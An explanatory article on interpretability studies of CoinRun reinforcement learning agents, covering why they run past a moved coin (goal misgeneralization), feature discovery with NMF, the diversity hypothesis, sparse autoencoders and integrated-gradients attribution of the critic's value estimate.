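# What the features of CoinRun agents show about why they ignore the coin

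## The game, the agents and the moved coin

CoinRun is a platform game that researchers at OpenAI built in 2018 to study reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The character starts at the left end of a level, and touching a coin at the right end earns the only reward. Neural networks learn to play CoinRun very well, but when experimenters put the coin elsewhere in the level, the networks usually run past it and continue to the end. At least one of these networks contains a component that responds to coins, so a failure to detect the coin doesn't obviously explain this behavior. The main studies of these networks appeared between 2020 and 2022.

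### A level of CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun. Stationary buzzsaws, enemies that walk back and forth, and chasms with lava at the bottom lie between the character and the coin, and touching any of them kills the character. There are also boxes, which the character can walk past or land on. The level ends when the character dies, when it touches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps; a good player needs between 50 and 500. Only touching the coin earns points. The game gives no reward for moving right or for reaching the wall that closes off the level beside the coin.

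A program generated each level from a number called a seed. It varied the number of sections, their length and height, and the density of obstacles, but it always put the coin at the same end of the level. The variety was meant to test whether a network had learned to play or had only memorised routes. With 500 training levels, one of the networks in the 2018 experiments solved about 99% of the levels it had trained on and 80% of new ones. With 16,000, it solved about 98% of both. So a network trained on enough levels can jump gaps and dodge enemies in places it has never seen.

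The network that controls the character receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, with the character at the centre. The image shows only part of the level, so the coin and the end wall are out of view for most of the run and appear at about the same time. Because touching the coin ends the level, the character never gets past a coin in training. Every coin in the training images is therefore in the right half of the image or at the character's position.

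The networks discussed here choose each move from one such image, with no memory of earlier ones. An agent that runs past a coin chooses those moves from images that show the coin. Once the coin has scrolled out of the window, the agent cannot remember it and turn back.

A single still image also doesn't show how fast the character is moving, which a player needs to know. In the original game, Cobbe and colleagues solved this by painting two small squares in the top left corner, whose shades give the horizontal and vertical velocity. A year later, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) released Procgen, a set of sixteen games with randomly generated levels. Its version of CoinRun has no velocity squares, which they note makes the game significantly harder. The difference matters because a network trained on the original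 game has learned to use the squares, and they are missing when it is tested in the Procgen version.

### The actor and the critic

Each of these agents is one neural network with two kinds of output. The first is the actor, also called the policy: a list of probabilities, one for each available action (left, right, jump and so on). The agent draws its next action at random according to those probabilities. The second output is the critic, or value function, a single number that estimates how much reward is still to come. Since the coin is the only reward, and each level has one coin, the number has a simple reading. If the coin is worth 1 and $T$ is the number of steps until the agent touches it, the critic estimates

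$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T} \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{coin}}\right], \qquad \gamma = 0.999,$$

where $s$ is the current image and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{coin}}$ equals 1 if the agent gets the coin and 0 if it doesn't. This is roughly the probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for delay. An agent certain to get a coin 100 steps away should have a value of about 0.90; at 500 steps, about 0.61.

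The training method for all of these networks was proximal policy optimization (PPO). It alternates between playing and updating. After a stretch of play, the algorithm compares how things turned out after each action with what the critic had predicted, and the difference is the action's *advantage*, $A$. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable in similar images and actions with a negative one less probable. To keep any single update from going too far, PPO looks at the ratio $r$ between an action's new probability and its old one, and maximises

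$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),$$

so that there is nothing to gain from pushing a good action beyond 1.2 times its old probability in one round. Meanwhile the algorithm adjusts the critic so that its predictions come closer to the rewards that actually followed.

The critic strongly affects how the actor is trained, but it plays no part in choosing actions afterwards. When the agent plays, it samples actions from the actor's probabilities, so deleting the critic from a trained network would not change the agent's behaviour. With PPO, the actor can in principle favour a move that leads to images the critic rates lower. Some other methods, such as deep Q-learning, choose actions by comparing estimated values. In those agents, a coin that raised the estimated value of walking towards it would directly make the agent more likely to do so.

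The actor and critic share the same image-processing layers, and training adjusts those layers to serve both. If one of these layers contains a feature that detects coins, it might be there because the actor uses it, because the critic uses it, or because both do, and finding the feature doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Channels, directions and features

The shared part of the network is convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5, over the image and computes one number, called an *activation*, at each position. Because the weights are the same at every position, a pattern that gives a high activation in one place gives a high activation anywhere else, except possibly near the edges of the image. The map of activations from one set of weights is a *channel*. Each layer has many channels, each with its own weights, and the next layer takes these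 maps as its input. In the network with the coin detector, most convolutional layers have 32 channels. The layers also set every negative activation to zero.

Now fix one position in the image. A layer with 32 channels gives 32 activations there, $a_1, \dots, a_{32}$, which one can treat as a point in a 32-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space is a choice of weights $v_1, \dots, v_{32}$, one per channel, and the response along the direction is the weighted sum

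$$v \cdot a = \sum_{c=1}^{32} v_c\, a_c .$$

A direction with all its weight on channel 7 is equivalent to channel 7, but one with weight spread across several channels can detect a pattern that no single channel isolates. In CoinRun, a *feature* is a direction that responds strongly where something recognisable, such as a buzzsaw or a coin, appears in the image.

A person decides whether a feature is "recognisable" by looking at examples, so the definition is looser than the algebra suggests. A direction that responds to coins may also respond to something else. A strong response depends only on the layers from the pixels up to the feature, so it doesn't show whether later layers use the feature.

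### Two sets of networks

Nearly everything known about the inside of CoinRun agents comes from two studies, each of a different network. The Hilton network is named after Jacob Hilton, who led the study of it at OpenAI in 2020. He and his colleagues started from the convolutional design of IMPALA, a reinforcement learning system from 2018, and simplified it to make its inner workings easier to understand. They cut the number of convolutional layers to five and removed the *residual connections*, shortcuts that carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. Without these shortcuts, all information has to pass through every layer. The simpler network still played well, failing about one level in 200.

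The Langosco networks came a year later. Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained them for *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to show what happens when the coin is moved, and did not design them to be easy to interpret. A revised version of the paper followed in 2022. The networks use IMPALA's residual design without its memory and were trained on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun.

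| | Hilton network | Langosco networks |
|---|---|---|
| Game version | Original CoinRun, velocity squares in the corner | Procgen CoinRun, no velocity squares |
| Convolutional part | Five layers, no residual connections | Deeper residual network, IMPALA style |
| Actor and critic | Share every layer except the last | Feedforward networks on top of a shared convolutional part |
| Training length | About 2 billion steps | 200 million steps |

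The agents in the two columns have different architectures and differ tenfold in training, so a finding about one needs to be checked before it is applied to the other. The game versions also differ. Koch and colleagues built their test levels from Procgen, so running the Hilton network on those levels changes both the position of the coin and the squares in the corner at once.

### The moved coin

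The agents trained on *ordinary levels*, in which the coin is beside the wall at the right-hand end. For their test, Koch and colleagues made *moved-coin levels*, in which the coin is at a random place that the character can reach and the rest of the game is unchanged. The agents still dodge the buzzsaws and clear the gaps, but they generally ignore the coin, though they sometimes bump into it on the way.

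Koch and colleagues called this a failure of objective robustness. It is now usually called *goal misgeneralization*, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The coin is the *intended target*, the thing the reward is for, and whatever the agent pursues instead is a *proxy*, something that correlated with the reward in training. The agent is a network that maps one image to a list of probabilities, so words like "goal" and "pursue" need some care. Koch and colleagues use them in a deliberately weak sense borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a goal if describing it as having one helps predict what it will do. The agent need not represent the goal explicitly.

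The behaviour becomes puzzling when we look inside the network. The Hilton network has a feature that responds to coins, and on ordinary levels a coin in view tends to raise the critic's estimate. From that alone, one would probably conclude that the agent pursues the coin. Yet this agent, too, runs past the coin when it has been moved. Either the coin feature does something other than guide the agent to coins, or it stops working as expected when the coin is in an unfamiliar place, or the actor does not use it.

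Training could not have ruled out this outcome. On an ordinary level, a character that reaches the end wall also gets the coin, and one that dies on the way does neither. If the reward were for reaching the end of the level instead, every possible way of playing would earn the same total. PPO learns only from the images, actions and rewards, which would all be the same, so it would make the same updates and produce the same network. More levels would not help, because even a hundred thousand levels with different gaps, enemies and platform heights would all have the coin at the end wall. Cobbe and colleagues also built a variant, CoinRun-Platforms, that scatters several coins at random over a larger level. An agent there has to explore and sometimes double back, and one that habitually headed right would keep missing coins.

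Nothing in training indicated which of the two the agent was meant to go for, so one might object that it is unfair to call this a failure. Koch and colleagues grant that expecting the agent to pick out the coin may seem unreasonable, but they argue that this is what makes the problem hard, because complex and realistic environments are also likely to contain things that track the reward reliably during training and stop tracking it later.

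If the rewards leave the goal open, the goal an agent learns depends on the bias of the network and the learning algorithm towards some solutions over others. Koch and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended target or easier to predict. Their hypothesis for CoinRun is that "keep moving right" is about as simple as a rule for choosing actions can be. A result in the Procgen paper fits this well. To find out what score is possible in each game without seeing it, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with its observations masked out. In CoinRun it scored 5 out of a possible 10, which means it got the coin about half the time. It cannot have been looking for coins, and the obvious way to get that score is to run right and jump. To get from there to a near-perfect score, a network has to learn to see buzzsaws, enemies and gaps, but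 it doesn't have to learn to steer towards a coin.

It is still unclear which proxy the agents follow. Koch and colleagues describe it in one place as "move right" and in another as reaching the far right end of the level. The first is a *directional proxy*, a tendency to keep going right whatever lies there, and the second is a *location proxy*, a preference for a place, here the end wall. An agent with either proxy would finish ordinary levels and run past a moved coin, so moving the coin cannot show which one it has.

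## Finding features for coins, walls and buzzsaws

A layer with 32 channels has infinitely many directions, and most of them don't respond to anything a person would recognise. Hilton and his colleagues needed a way to choose promising directions and a way to see what each one responds to. A technique that works well on networks trained on photographs failed on CoinRun, and their explanation of the failure affects how much we can conclude from the coin feature they eventually found.

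### Clouds of colour

Gradient-based feature visualization constructs an image that makes a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats. This produces recognisable textures and shapes for GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. For the Hilton network, it produced shapeless clouds of colour in every layer except the first, which computes simple filters of the raw pixels and gave images comparable to GoogLeNet's.

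A common remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random between steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The team tried larger and smaller shifts, which had no effect, and thought rotation and rescaling were less suitable for a game whose images don't keep their meaning when tilted or resized. Because the clouds contained a lot of extreme colours, such as pure red or pure cyan, they added a penalty on strong activations in the first layer. This shrank the extreme patches but revealed nothing behind them. They also tried optimising for directions that combine several channels, instead of for one neuron, and tried matching the activations of a real game image.

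Finally, they retrained the network on more varied pictures, with randomly generated sprites (the small images that represent characters and objects) or with added noise. They also briefly tried adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, but none of these changes improved the visualizations.

The team's explanation is that CoinRun requires very little visual ability. A network can tell the objects apart by small configurations of pixels, and these shortcuts work well on images from the game. But almost none of the possible 64 by 64 images looks like CoinRun, and an optimiser that starts from noise can end up at any of them, where the shortcuts behave unpredictably. More varied sprites did not fix this, which the team attributes to simple shortcuts still being enough to solve the modified game.

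If they are right, the network's coin detector could be as narrow as a test for a yellowish curve of a certain size. The label "coin" would then describe what it detects during play fairly well, but would not reliably predict how it responds to unfamiliar images.

### From game frames to sixteen directions

The method that worked uses real frames from the game. The team let the agent play, saved a few thousand frames spaced well apart, and recorded the activations in layer 2b, the third of the five convolutional layers. They chose this layer because interpretable features were much harder to find in the others. The low-level features seemed to be mostly memorised colour configurations, and the high-level ones responded to mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. The small number of layers helped because the object detectors ended up together in layer 2b. In a deeper network, they were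 spread over several layers and mixed with less readable features.

Each unit in layer 2b depends on a window of 24 by 24 pixels, a little over a third of the image's width. This size results from a 7 by 7 convolution, a pooling step that merges each 2 by 2 block into one value, a 5 by 5 convolution, and the layer's own 5 by 5 convolution. On an ordinary level, a window centred on the coin will usually also contain part of the end wall.

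The next step was to put the activations into one large table $X$, with a row for every position in every frame and a column for each of the 32 channels. If the convolutions preserve the size of the image, as is usual, layer 2b has 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, so 3,000 frames would give about three million rows. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) then approximates the table by a product of two much thinner ones:

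$$X \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0.$$

With 16 directions, $H$ has 16 rows of 32 weights, and each row is a direction. $W$ has 16 columns, which give the strength of each direction at every position in every frame. The method applies here because the layer has set all negative activations to zero. Since neither $H$ nor $W$ may contain negative numbers, the directions can't cancel one another, which tends to make each one interpretable on its own.

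Although NMF can combine several channels into one direction, each direction it found had nearly all its weight on a single channel, so it mostly selected the more informative channels. The team later got more useful directions by applying NMF to attributions, as the next section explains.

NMF produces directions as unlabeled lists of weights. To interpret a direction, the team found the frames and positions where it responded most strongly and cut out the image patch at each one. Someone then looked at these patches, called *dataset examples*, and labeled the direction.

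### What the directions respond to

The labels for the 16 directions fall into a few groups.

| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Walls | Short left-facing wall; long left-facing wall |
| Platforms and steps | Left end of platform (two directions); right end of platform (two directions); step |
| Boxes | Left edge of box; top left corner of box |
| Hazards and characters | Buzzsaw; buzzsaw or platform; agent or enemy moving right |
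| Coin | Coin |
| Screen edges and mixtures | Velocity squares or left edge of screen; top or right edge of screen; left end of platform or bottom or right of screen |

Much of this list consists of things a character meets when it runs right: walls that face it, near edges of boxes, and places where a platform starts or stops. Only one direction is labeled "coin". The level ends in a long left-facing wall beside the coin, so the network probably has separate directions that respond to the coin and to that wall.

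Several of the labels are doubtful. Some name two unrelated things, and the last one in the table ended in a question mark in the original. Two directions share the label "left end of platform", and two share "right end of platform", with no explanation of how the directions in each pair differ. Each label is a hand-written hypothesis about what a direction represents, based on a few patches that show little of the surrounding image.

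The patches can also mislead because they are the most extreme cases. Hilton later gave the example of the "buzzsaw or platform" direction from this list. Every dataset example for it contains a buzzsaw, but in play it often responds to platforms without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direction responds with strength 10 to the edge of a platform and that a buzzsaw on the platform adds 2. Platforms with buzzsaws will produce the strongest responses, at 12, and fill the top examples. A person looking at those examples could easily mistake the direction for a buzzsaw detector, although most of its response comes from the platform.

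The same could happen with coins. On ordinary levels the coin is always beside the end wall, so a direction that responds to the coin alone would have much the same dataset examples as one that needs both the coin and the wall. Other directions respond to walls without any coin, so the network can at least detect walls separately. This is the best evidence that the coin direction doesn't need the wall. Telling the two possibilities apart would require images of coins without the wall, and training on ordinary levels provides none.

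### The coin feature across the screen

Ordinary dataset examples don't show where in the image a response occurs. That is a drawback in CoinRun, where the character is always at the centre and the velocity squares are always in the top left corner. So the team made a second version that keeps position. For each position in turn, they found the frame with the strongest response there and placed its patch at that position in a composite picture. They limited how often one frame could appear and made the picture transparent where the response was weak.

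For the coin direction, the right half of this picture shows coins. There are also white squares in the top left corner, because the direction responds strongly when the horizontal velocity square is white, meaning the character is moving right at full speed. A network can use one channel for both purposes because the velocity squares never move. Its later, fully connected layers have separate weights for different positions, so they can use a response in the corner as a measure of speed and a response elsewhere as a sign of a coin.

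The name "coin feature" is therefore convenient but incomplete. A change in the feature's total activation might have nothing to do with coins, and deleting the feature also removes some of the network's information about the agent's speed. The feature also registers running right, and the agent is suspected of having learned simply to go right. This overlap is weak evidence for that suspicion, because layer 2b has only 32 channels and the network may use one for both purposes just to save space.

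Most of the left half of the picture is transparent because coins never appear there in training frames. A coin there would probably still activate the feature, since the convolution applies the same weights everywhere. It is much less certain how the later layers would respond, because they were never trained on frames with a coin on that side. After an agent runs past a moved coin, the coin is in this half of the image.

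### The diversity hypothesis

Layer 2b detects objects and their positions, which are exactly what CoinRun's level generator randomises. This match led Hilton and his colleagues to propose the *diversity hypothesis*, which says that a network will usually form features a person can interpret at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if its training varied enough at that level. They argue for "only if" because a network trained on too little variety can rely on the quirks of its training levels, so it need not develop features general enough for a person to recognise. They say the "if" part often holds in practice, but not always, because a feature must also be relevant to the task.

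To test the idea, they trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then independently scored eight features of each network, without being told how many levels it had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same objects and its effect on the value estimate made sense. One that focused on background scenery, for instance, scored badly. The table gives averages over the two networks, and the scores are also averaged over both researchers.

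| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 67% | 13% (6–23%) |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% (70–96%) |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so the differences between them appear only on new levels. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly as the character advanced, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps were left. The features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects.

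The trend is large, but the scoring was rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other judged only 9% interpretable. The researchers could also sometimes guess that a network had trained on few levels, because its value estimate rose so smoothly. They stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, because the work was tedious, and this could have biased the result. They describe the numbers as primarily illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

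The scoring is also less useful for explaining why agents ignore the coin, because a coin feature that raises the value estimate counts as a success even if the actor doesn't use it. An agent could therefore get a perfect interpretability score and still run past every moved coin.

The experiment varied the number of levels but never the position of the coin. Hilton and his colleagues did not apply their hypothesis to changes in the coin's position, so what it implies about the coin is an inference.

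As the character runs and jumps towards the end of a level, the coin appears at many places in the right half of the screen. That may well be diverse enough to produce a feature that finds the coin wherever it appears there. But the relation between the coin and the end wall has no diversity. If the hypothesis is right, we should expect a readable feature that responds when the coin is in view, but we have no reason to expect the network to have learned to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. The separate wall directions show that layer 2b hasn't completely merged the two. Later layers, whose features the team found hard to decipher, might still combine them into a single signal that the level is nearly over.

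### Sparse autoencoders on game agents

The NMF described above looks for 16 directions in a layer of 32 channels. If a network stores more features than it has channels, with each one spread over several channels, a method that compresses will miss some of them. Researchers who study language models have largely turned to *sparse autoencoders* for this reason. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce the activations $h$ of another network by way of a longer list of numbers $z$, most of which are zero for any given input. One common version minimises

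$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z \ge 0,$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\beta$ sets the penalty on the total size of the entries in $z$. Each entry of $z$ that is ever active corresponds to a direction in the original layer, and researchers interpret it much as Hilton's team did, by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

A master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarised in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, applied the method to an agent very like the Hilton network, with five convolutional layers based on Hilton's design. The agent plays Heist, another Procgen game, in which the character must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order to reach a gem. The autoencoders had four times as many entries as the layer had channels and reproduced the activations almost perfectly, but they revealed no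 further structure. The original network used the same channels for all the keys and the gem, with a different level of activation for each, and the autoencoders also shared entries between objects instead of learning one entry per object. By setting a single entry to particular values, the researcher could send the agent to several different objects. But most of these edits needed values far beyond the normal range, so they are weak evidence about how the agent normally chooses.

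DuPlessie had partial success with a different kind of agent in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*. He trained 24 deep Q-networks on the Atari game Ms. Pacman and, for each, an autoencoder with 2,048 entries on a layer of 512 neurons. Many entries were interpretable, both in what activated them and in how removing them changed the network's preferred moves. But 70 to 85% of the entries never activated, and in 17 of the 24 autoencoders fewer than 512 did, which is less than one per neuron. A small game network may not have thousands of features to find. One of the entries DuPlessie examined closely had two meanings, rather like the CoinRun direction that responds to coins and to speed, even though the autoencoder had plenty of unused entries that could have separated the two.

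Sometimes the simpler method of inspecting channels one by one is enough. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this for the 96 channels of an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and could label all but 21. Most of the labels concern the direction in which a box or the agent will move. The team tested these by changing the activations to make the agent choose a different move, which worked in 88% of cases for the box and agent movement channels together. This is a much stronger test of a label than dataset examples, because it shows that the agent's choice of move depends on the channel.

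The clearest success for sparse autoencoders comes from a game designed to make the relevant concepts easy to tell apart. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to sort shapes into four buckets and work out by trial and error which of two hidden rules applied. Entries that were at least 80% precise for a particular shape or bucket covered, on average, 89% of the decisions involving it. Some entries matched steps in a strategy, such as trying a move that fits one rule at the start of an episode. The team notes that the result covers only two closely related rules. Those rules also assign every shape to a different bucket, so the agent lost points unless it learned to distinguish them. CoinRun's training doesn't penalize an agent in this way for failing to distinguish the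 coin from the end wall.

No one appears to have published a sparse autoencoder trained on a CoinRun agent. The nearest recent work is *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024), which adds a module that groups the network's internal states during training. In CoinRun the groups were clearly separated, whereas a standard plot of an ordinary PPO agent's states showed no clear clusters. But each group contains whole frames from similar situations, so the method doesn't isolate a response to the coin.

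*200 COP in MI*, an earlier list of open problems, suggested building on the Hilton team's techniques to predict from a CoinRun agent's internals that it would pursue the wrong goal. A sparse autoencoder might find features that NMF missed. But if it were trained only on ordinary levels, its data would have the same gap, because the coin and the end wall always appear together in those levels.

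## Attribution on ordinary levels

Dataset examples show what makes a feature respond, but not how the response affects the rest of the network. Hilton and his colleagues studied this using *attribution*, which divides one of the network's outputs among the activations that produced it. They applied it mainly to the critic, and on ordinary levels the coin usually contributed positively to its value estimate.

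### Integrated gradients for a hidden layer

Let $x$ be the image and $A(x)$ the activations it produces in layer 2b, the layer with the object detectors. Everything after that layer is a function $F$ that turns those activations into a value estimate, so

$$V(x) = F(A(x)).$$

$A(x)$ is a list of roughly 33,000 numbers, and the task is to give each of them a share of the value.

A simple way to attribute the value to the activations is to multiply each activation by the gradient, which is how fast the value changes with that activation. This works perfectly if $F$ is linear. But the gradient describes $F$ only very close to the current activations, where $F$ may have levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient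 is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the function to 0. A critic could easily level off in this way, because its estimate has almost no room to rise when the agent is almost certain to get the coin.

Their solution, *integrated gradients*, adds up the gradient along a whole path instead of reading it at the end. Hilton's team used the straight line from zero to $A(x)$. This amounts to turning up all the activations of layer 2b together, with a dial $\alpha$ that goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the value changes along the line at the rate

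$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F(\alpha A(x)) = \sum_i A_i(x)\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha A(x)).$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $F(A(x)) - F(0)$, and therefore

$$V(x) - F(0) = \sum_i \underbrace{A_i(x) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha}_{\text{attribution to activation } i}.$$

The attributions sum exactly to the value estimate minus $F(0)$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call *completeness*. One can therefore also sum them over a channel or a region of the screen.

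The derivation needs $F$ to have a gradient almost everywhere on the line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) cautions that networks that take maxima don't always satisfy this. For example, $\max(a_1, a_2)$ has no gradient anywhere on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The Hilton network pools neighbouring activations with a root of summed squares instead of a maximum, which the team chose to get more continuous gradients. This problem is therefore probably minor here.

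The starting point matters more. $F(0)$ is the value estimate when every neuron in layer 2b outputs zero, which may never happen with a real frame. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a starting point where the output is close to zero, because the attributions then account for the whole output. In the Hilton network, $F(0)$ is of the same order as the average value estimate, so the attributions account only for the difference from a fairly ordinary value. An attribution of +0.02 to the coin also doesn't mean the estimate would fall by 0.02 if someone painted the coin out. As Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) point out in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, the attributions add up to the effect of resetting all the neurons in a layer, but need not match the effect of resetting only some.

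### NMF on attributions

NMF searches for directions that reproduce as much of its input as possible. If the input is activations, a platform edge that produces strong activations in many frames is likely to get its own direction even if it barely affects the value. An attribution combines how strongly a neuron responds with how much that response changes the output. By applying NMF to attributions, the team found features that mattered to the critic's output.

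NMF requires non-negative numbers, but attributions can be negative, so the team split the table of attributions $T$ into its positive and negative parts, $T = T^+ - T^-$, and stacked one on top of the other. The stacked table has twice as many rows but the same 32 columns, so NMF finds one set of directions for both parts. As before, each direction had most of its weight on one channel.

The difference is clearest with few directions. With four, NMF on attributions found buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. The first four directions from activations were short walls, long walls, the left ends of platforms, and a mixture of the velocity squares and the left edge of the screen.

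None of the four directions derived from attributions represents walls, although layer 2b can detect them. Attribution to a wall channel would mostly fall outside these directions, in the remainder that the team's full interface shows as a "residual". Someone who looked only at the four coloured features would see the coin's contribution but could easily miss that of the wall beside it. The team also chose these directions by their effect on the critic, so a feature that mattered only to the actor might not appear.

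### Good news and bad news

The team gave each direction a colour and laid the attributions over the game image, showing positive and negative ones in separate pictures. They called the positive ones "good news" and the negative ones "bad news", since the value estimate is roughly the agent's chance of finishing the level. Their interface shows both pictures for every frame of a run.

As expected, coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative. Buzzsaws were less consistent. In the team's example frame, the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution at a neighbouring one. The team didn't count how often the signs were as expected, so "usually" is their judgement from looking at many frames.

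The critic predicts reward for the agent as it actually behaves, so "good news" about the coin doesn't necessarily mean the agent is pursuing it. Suppose an agent ignores coins and simply runs right. On an ordinary level, a coin comes into view only when this agent has survived nearly the whole course and is about to run into the coin. A good critic should raise its estimate at that moment. We should therefore expect positive attribution to the coin on ordinary levels whether the agent pursues the coin, the wall or the direction right.

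The attributions were also very sparse. The illustrated frame had about 4,000 combinations of position and feature (about 1,000 positions and four features), and the ten largest attributions made up more than 80% of the total, counting negative attributions as positive. The team thinks the simple pixel shortcuts described earlier might explain the sparsity, since only a few positions would then respond to each object. The raw maps consisted of tiny dots, so the team blurred them to make the size of a coloured patch show the strength of the attribution. The blurring makes the location of each attribution somewhat imprecise.

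### Two hallucinations

Some of the best evidence that the critic uses the coin feature comes from mistakes. The team searched for moments when things turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. They used *generalized advantage estimation*, the same calculation that supplies the advantages in PPO training. It starts from the one-step surprise

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

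where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and adds up the surprises that follow, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda = 0.999 \times 0.95$ per step. If the value estimate jumps for a single frame and then falls back, the surprises around that frame are large, and the frame stands out.

In one such frame, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. The network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as if it were a coin. In another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for one step. The network responded to the character, crouching in gray-blue against a mottled background, as if it were a buzzsaw. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but the attribution map put most of the effect on the character.

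These cases are more convincing than an ordinary attribution map because the object wasn't there. On an ordinary level, the estimate might rise near the coin for other reasons, such as the wall or the lack of further obstacles. A patch of background gives the estimate no real reason to rise, so the coin feature is a good explanation of the jump. The first case also fits the earlier suggestion that the coin detector responds rather narrowly to a curve of a certain colour.

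But the false coin appeared beside a wall, so this case can't show how the critic would respond to a coin with no wall nearby. The 3-point jump also doesn't mean that coins matter a third as much as buzzsaws, which produced a 9-point fall, because an accurate estimate that starts at 95% can rise by only 5 points.

In the buzzsaw frame, most of the features also had large positive and large negative attributions at the same time, and much of the total fell into the residual. Hilton and his colleagues had no good explanation, but they wondered whether features interact in more complicated ways when the network produces extreme outputs. They also noted that NMF weights all frames equally, so a few unusual ones have little influence on the directions it finds. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so they are evidence only about the critic.

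### Why the signs can mislead

Hilton and his colleagues' best guess is that *collinearity* causes the unexpected signs. When two quantities always rise and fall together, data can reveal their combined effect but not their separate effects. In CoinRun, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. In the researchers' example, a critic should raise its estimate by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. It could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with much the same result in training.

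Let $c$ be 1 if the coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and define $w$ the same way for the wall. The team's two possibilities are $c + w$ and $3c - w$. A third, hypothetical possibility that is not in their article is $2cw$, with which the critic would respond only when the coin and wall are both in view. All three functions equal 0 when neither object is in view and 2 when both are.

To find the attributions, let $c$ and $w$ rise together from 0 to 1, so that $c = w = \alpha$. The gradient of $c + w$ is $(1, 1)$ everywhere, and the gradient of $3c - w$ is $(3, -1)$ everywhere, so those are also their attributions. The gradient of $2cw$ is $(2w, 2c)$, which equals $(2\alpha, 2\alpha)$ on the line, and

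$$\int_0^1 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 1.$$

So the product also has attributions of $(1, 1)$.

| | $c + w$ | $3c - w$ | $2cw$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value with both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution to coin and wall | 1 and 1 | 3 and −1 | 1 and 1 |
| Value of a coin alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Value of a wall alone | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Attribution does separate $3c - w$ from the other two. But $c + w$ and $2cw$ have the same values in training and the same attributions, even though a coin on its own in the middle of a level would raise the estimate by a point under $c + w$ and have no effect under $2cw$. A map of an ordinary level would show "good news" at the coin in both cases.

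The false coin beside the wall doesn't help to choose between the three functions, because adding a coin when a wall is already in view raises all of them, by 1, 3 and 2 points respectively. The observed jump of 3 points doesn't favour $3c - w$ either, because the gain of 2 points is invented.

More generally, take any function of the form $pc + qw + kcw$, where $k$ is the strength of the interaction. Training fixes only the sum $p + q + k = 2$. The attributions are $p + k/2$ for the coin and $q + k/2$ for the wall, and a coin alone is worth $p$. So the attribution to the coin differs from the value of a coin alone by $k/2$, and we cannot work out $k$ from attributions on ordinary levels. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between features. The example is idealised, because in play one object may scroll into view slightly before the other, and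 a few such frames might constrain the critic a little.

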